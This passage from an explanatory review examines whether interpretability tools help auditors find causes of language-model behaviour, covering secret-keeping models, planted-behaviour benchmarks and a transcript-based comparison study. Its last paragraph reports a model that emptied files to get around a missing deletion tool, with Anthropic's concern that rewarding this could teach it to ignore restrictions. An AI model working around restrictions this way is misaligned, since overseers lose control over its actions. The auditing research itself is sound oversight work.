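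A trained explainer can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles trained on the activations of models that had been trained to keep a secret word. These oracles became unable to report particular concepts. When an oracle does not report a concept, the cause may therefore be its training rather than the concept's absence. Testing the oracle on activations known to contain the concept would help distinguish the two.

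### Did the features lead to the discovery?

An auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed because of what the model says rather than the model's internal features. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark with planted behaviours, controls for this by giving every method the same questions and the model's answers to them. It also varies whether the model explains itself faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, ordinary prompting did at least as well as every method that used internal information.

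Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program sampled responses mainly to real users' prompts, and a language model flagged unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

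These experiments provided questions with known answers. A second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAE features with written labels, up to five times per question. The final set contained 1,294 questions about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

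None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different numbers of tool calls and token positions, and no difference was statistically significant. The result was similar with agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The result is also notable because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three authors had helped develop natural language autoencoders.

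Some of the tools' outputs led the agent to better answers, but others misled it or left out what it needed. The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause explicitly only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools had done better on planted behaviours. Training a model to keep a secret word, for instance, can make that word show up in its activations when it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to notice that the word is out of place. The causes of natural behaviours are usually in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of many ordinary concepts matters.

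The agent in this test could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to causal tests such as those on Mythos. It also covers only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses and had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal.

People often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause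 was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The autoencoders may have made the correct guess more credible, but people could have thought of it without them.

This test starts after someone has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual, and the Mythos system card has an example. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript in which a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. The model needed to delete files for a task, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. A feature for a familiar emotion led people to a fault in the training environment. Anthropic does not report whether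 a reader with only the transcripts would have found it too.
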